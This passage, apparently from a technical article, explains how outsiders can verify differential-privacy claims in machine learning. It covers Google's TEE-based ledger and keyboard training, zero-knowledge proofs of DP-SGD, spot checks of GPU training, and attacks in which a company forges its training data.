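The operator could also combine Anna's data with made-up data from fake clients. This defeats secure aggregation but not differential privacy, which holds whatever the other records contain.

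Eichner and colleagues at Google prevent the other attacks with a central service called the ledger, which runs in a TEE and holds the private keys for everything people upload. Each upload comes with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it, their privacy settings and how many times each may use the data. The encryption binds the policy to the upload, so the operator cannot replace it with a less strict one. The ledger gives a decryption key only to a program that runs in a TEE and whose hash appears in the policy, and it records every use. It keeps the keys and this record together in memory, so an operator who restarts the ledger to erase the record also destroys the keys and makes the uploads unreadable.

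The operator might still show auditors a strict policy and send Anna's phone a lax one. To prevent this, Eichner and colleagues publish every policy, along with the ledger's software, in a public log run by an independent non-profit. Nobody can change or remove an entry without outsiders noticing. A phone uploads data only if it receives proof that the policy and the ledger's software are both in the log. Anyone who monitors the log can therefore list every program that could process data from any phone.

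A company can keep part of its processing secret without weakening the guarantee. Differential privacy holds no matter what each person's data contain, so unpublished code can transform the data one person at a time. The published code has to clear the secret code's memory between people, and it has to do the clipping and add the noise itself.

Google first used this design for statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that Gboard, Google's keyboard app, took two days to find 3,600 Indonesian words missing from its dictionary, with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 per device per week. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), Lagzdin and Ramage describe a system in which a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and Google sees only noisy totals. They give a guarantee of ε = 1 per user. Cheu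 and colleagues, describing the same system, treat each upload as a privacy unit, so a person who uploads several transcripts may have weaker protection.

### Training the keyboard model on encrypted text

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues extended the design to training neural networks. In Google's earlier keyboard system, phones kept their text and sent model updates. Now they upload the training data in encrypted form, and all the training happens on Google's servers. This reverses the original idea of federated learning, which was to leave the raw data on the device. Daly and colleagues define it more broadly, requiring that people control which programs can use their data and how those programs anonymise the results, wherever the computation happens.

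The system works as follows:

1. A phone downloads a public key and an access policy, and checks that the public log contains the policy and the software of the service that issued the key. The policy includes the whole training program, written in Python, and the hashes of the software that runs it.
2. The phone encrypts its training examples, binds them to the policy and uploads them. It has nothing more to do.
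3. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. A key service, which has taken over the ledger's role, releases the decryption keys only if the program and the software match the policy.
4. The program chooses the uploads for each round and distributes the work among other TEEs, after checking their attestations.
5. The program trains the model with a form of DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds, and releases only models that include this noise.
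6. With each release, the program updates a record at the key service. Google therefore can't rewind the program to get the same model again with different noise.

The last rule also applies after a crash. Suppose the program saves its progress after every round and releases a model every 10 rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it can resume from the save made after any of rounds 200 to 205. Resuming from an earlier save would release the model from round 200 a second time.

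Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on one Japanese and one English language model, then tested English models on people's phones. Both systems used 6,500 devices per round.

| Measure | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions used | 8.5 million devices over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days |
| English model, 5,000 rounds: most rounds any device joined | 8 | 3 |
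| English model: fewest rounds between two uses of a device | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Live test: privacy loss ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The 38 days in the first row include 3,000 rounds of training, while the six days cover only data collection, so the two periods are not directly comparable. But the new system reached more people. The earlier one used 24% of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, and it was more likely to use phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new one used every upload it had collected by the time training began.

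Having all the data in advance also reduces the noise. The amount of correlated noise required for the same guarantee depends on how many times each upload is used and how far apart the uses are. The English model needs 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 32.5 million in total, and Google had collected 11.8 million uploads. If the program works through them in a fixed order, it uses each upload at most three times, about 1,800 rounds apart. In the earlier system, the schedule depended on when people charged their phones, and one device could take part up to eight times.

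Each group in the live test had 3.5 million devices. The best new model matched the existing one on the main typing measures, including words per minute and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Its ρ was a third of the existing model's when recalculated for the same noise mechanism. ε fell by a smaller proportion, from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A US English model from 2023 already had a ρ of 0.25, though it trained for far fewer rounds. The more important advance is that outsiders can now check that the server adds the noise.

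### What the hardware does not protect

The new system has trained models with up to 10 million parameters, while VaultGemma has a billion. The TEEs run on ordinary processors, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the protected area. The system could train a small pneumonia classifier. Eichner and colleagues suggest this kind of central processing as a simpler alternative to federated learning between organisations. The five hospitals could upload encrypted X-rays to the company instead of each running part of the training.

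Google can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. The guarantee therefore can't use amplification by sampling, which works only if the observer doesn't know who is in a batch. Daly and colleagues propose shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify, or having the program fetch more uploads than it needs so that Google can't tell which ones it used. Either change would lower the proven ρ for the same noise.

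A more serious problem is that TEEs leak information through side channels. An operator who cannot read the protected memory can still observe, for example, how long a computation takes, how large the messages are and which parts of memory the program uses. On AMD's processors, the same value at the same memory address is always encrypted the same way, so the operator can also see whether a value has changed. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly discover side channels that can invalidate a TEE's guarantees, and that they expect more. Leaking the noise added for differential privacy could be as harmful as leaking the data.

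Programmers can write code whose memory use does not depend on the data, but such code runs considerably slower. Eichner and colleagues had not added such defences to their programs. They also excluded attacks by people with physical access to the hardware, for which they knew of no remedy. This gap is significant when the party people want protection from also runs the data centre.

Uploading the raw text makes a failure more serious, because an attacker who defeats the TEE could get what people typed. Under the earlier system, an attacker who broke into the server might get model updates or, with secure aggregation, only sums of thousands of them. The key service deletes its keys after a set time, for example 30 days, but outsiders cannot verify this because a TEE has no reliable clock of its own.

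Gascón and Raykova use cryptography to reduce the dependence on hardware. In their system for usage statistics, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server adds up the messages without decrypting them, even inside the TEE, so breaking the hardware does not expose individual values. But the protocol computes sums, whereas the keyboard system needs the actual text to compute gradients.

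People also have to trust the software on their own phones, which is supposed to check the log and encrypt the data. Eichner and colleagues publish its source code, but the apps that include it may be proprietary, and outsiders may not be able to reproduce the finished app from source code.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of DP-SGD

Suppose the hospitals have already given the company their X-rays in readable form. It is too late to hide the images from the company, but the patients still need protection from the clinics that will use the model. The company can offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else, that it ran DP-SGD on a particular dataset with particular settings. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the model.

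In Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, the company and the auditor proceed in three stages:

1. The company commits to the training data. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the auditor cannot see the contents and the company cannot change them later.
2. The two parties create a random seed together. The company commits to a secret random number k, and only then does the auditor send another random number r. The seed is s = k ⊕ r, which combines the two bit by bit: a bit of s is 1 if the corresponding bits of k and r differ.
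3. The company trains the model, taking all its randomness from s, and proves that it carried out every step correctly. This covers the choice of batches, the gradients, the clipping, the noise and the updates.

Both the company and the auditor must contribute to the seed. If the company chose its own randomness, it could train many times and keep the run with the most convenient noise. If the auditor chose the seed, it could work out the noise and subtract it. The seed is therefore the XOR of the company's k and the auditor's r, so k = 0110 and r = 1010 give 1100. The company has to fix k before it sees r, so it cannot control the seed. The auditor cannot compute the seed because it never learns k.

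Such proofs are extremely slow. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) attributes this to the huge number of elementary operations in a training run, which forces the two parties to exchange a lot of data. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore proved only the training of a logistic regression on features from a fixed, pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 images, 225 steps took about 100 hours, or 27 minutes each. The classifier reached 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Stopping after four hours gave 80% at ε = 0.18. According to Ge and colleagues, such proofs can make training more than 1,000 times slower for a network with just 10 million parameters.

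A valid proof can also certify the wrong procedure. Shamsabadi and colleagues shuffled the data and split it into batches, but calculated ε for independent sampling, so the certified ε could be too low. They say their protocol could support independent sampling with negligible overhead.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) made the proofs much easier to check. It proves each training step separately and folds each new proof into the previous one, so the final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes however long training lasts. Anyone can check it in 2 to 5 milliseconds, whereas only the auditor who took part can check a proof from Confidential-DPproof. The company's own work still grows in proportion to the number of examples. The tests used at most 16,000 images, and one of the networks had 101,770 parameters.

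In VeriDP, the company computes the seed from its own secret number and a hash of the commitment to that number, with no contribution from an auditor. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that this prevents the company from searching for a favourable seed, because it has to commit before it proves anything. But it seems the company could try many secret numbers in private and publish only the commitment that gives the noise it prefers.

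For convex losses, verifying a privacy guarantee can take less computation than training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* presents a nearly optimal private algorithm whose guarantee an outsider can verify with one gradient per record and about log₂ n random draws per parameter, where n is the number of records. For 100,000 records, that is about 17 draws per parameter. The result does not cover deep networks.

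### Spot checks on untrusted GPUs

Ge and colleagues certify the training of larger networks by replacing the cryptographic proof with trusted hardware. The simplest design would run all of DP-SGD inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but only the newest GPUs fully support this. In a CPU's TEE, training language models took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU, and training an image classifier took 20 times as long.

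They therefore leave the heavy computation to the company's GPUs and use the TEE to check it. The TEE holds the official copy of the model. Each step works as follows:

1. The TEE tells the GPU which examples to use.
2. The GPU computes the gradients, clips and averages them, and sends the average to the TEE.
3. The TEE rejects the average if it is longer than C. Otherwise it decides at random, with a probability such as 10%, whether to recompute the average itself.
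4. The TEE generates the noise and updates the model. It then sends the GPU the seed for the noise, so that the GPU can update its own copy.

Training continues while the TEE runs its checks. At the end, the TEE issues a certificate if every check succeeded. The TEE does not reveal to the GPU which steps it will check, so a company that cheats often will almost certainly be caught. With a 10% checking rate, the chance of catching at least one of 50 forged averages is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

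The table shows the slowdown compared with private training on the same GPU without checks. The language tasks fine-tune versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

| Task | Share of steps checked | Slowdown | Chance of catching 50 forged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 10% | 4.4% to 14.9% | 99.5% |
| Language tasks | 15% | 11.7% to 30.2% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 13.0% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 30.6% | 92% |

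An honest GPU and the TEE get slightly different results because they round numbers differently, so the TEE must tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest company could hide a small deliberate change in each discrepancy. Ge and colleagues add up the discrepancies found in the checks and stop the training if the total exceeds a limit. For GPT-2, if the hidden changes add up to more than 9.5 times C over a whole run, the company has at most a 5% chance of getting its certificate.

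A few forged steps may escape detection, and Ge and colleagues tested what a company could gain from them. In their attack, the company trains a second model without privacy and sends forged averages that pull the official model towards it. Fifty forged steps at ε = 2 improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on all but one task, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They also ran two membership inference attacks and found no measurable increase in leakage. A longer attack at ε = 8, with 120 of 5,000 steps forged, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 85%.

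The formal guarantee is much weaker than these experiments suggest. A forged average can be any vector of length C, so the company could send one vector if Anna's X-ray is in the data and the opposite one if it is not. With batches of 600, the difference between the two is 1,200 times the change the noise is calibrated to hide. Ge and colleagues estimate that M forged steps out of T can multiply ε by about 2N√(M/T), where N is the number of records. For 100,000 records and 10,000 steps, a single forged step multiplies ε by about 2,000, and checking 10% of steps would miss it nine times out of ten.

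The certificate is therefore good evidence that a company did not reduce the noise to get a more accurate model, but it does not strictly prove the stated ε. Ge and colleagues reply that targeting one person would not improve accuracy. A company that wanted to expose Anna could also publish her X-ray, since it has the image. The certificate does not hide the data from the company, which stores every record on its own machines and learns the noise after each step. It also depends on the TEE, so a company that can break the hardware can forge the certificate.

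### Forged training data

A certificate for DP-SGD covers the records that the company used in training, which may not be the records it received. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine cryptographic schemes for certifying properties of models, such as accuracy, fairness or private training. They found that six, including Confidential-DPproof, were at least partly vulnerable to companies that forge their training data. In one attack, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy and then classified only 30% of new examples correctly.

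The company could weaken Anna's privacy by putting ten copies of her X-ray into the dataset before committing to it. Every step of the proof would still be correct, but a guarantee of ε = 0.5 per record would become ε = 5 for her image. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that a company could spread information from one record to others before the commitment, and suggest extending the proof to rule this out. Google's keyboard system is less exposed to this attack because the phones encrypt their own data and the operator cannot copy one person's text into another person's upload.

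The hospitals could prevent this kind of forgery themselves by publishing a commitment to the exact set of X-rays before handing them over, and then accepting only a proof that refers to that commitment.
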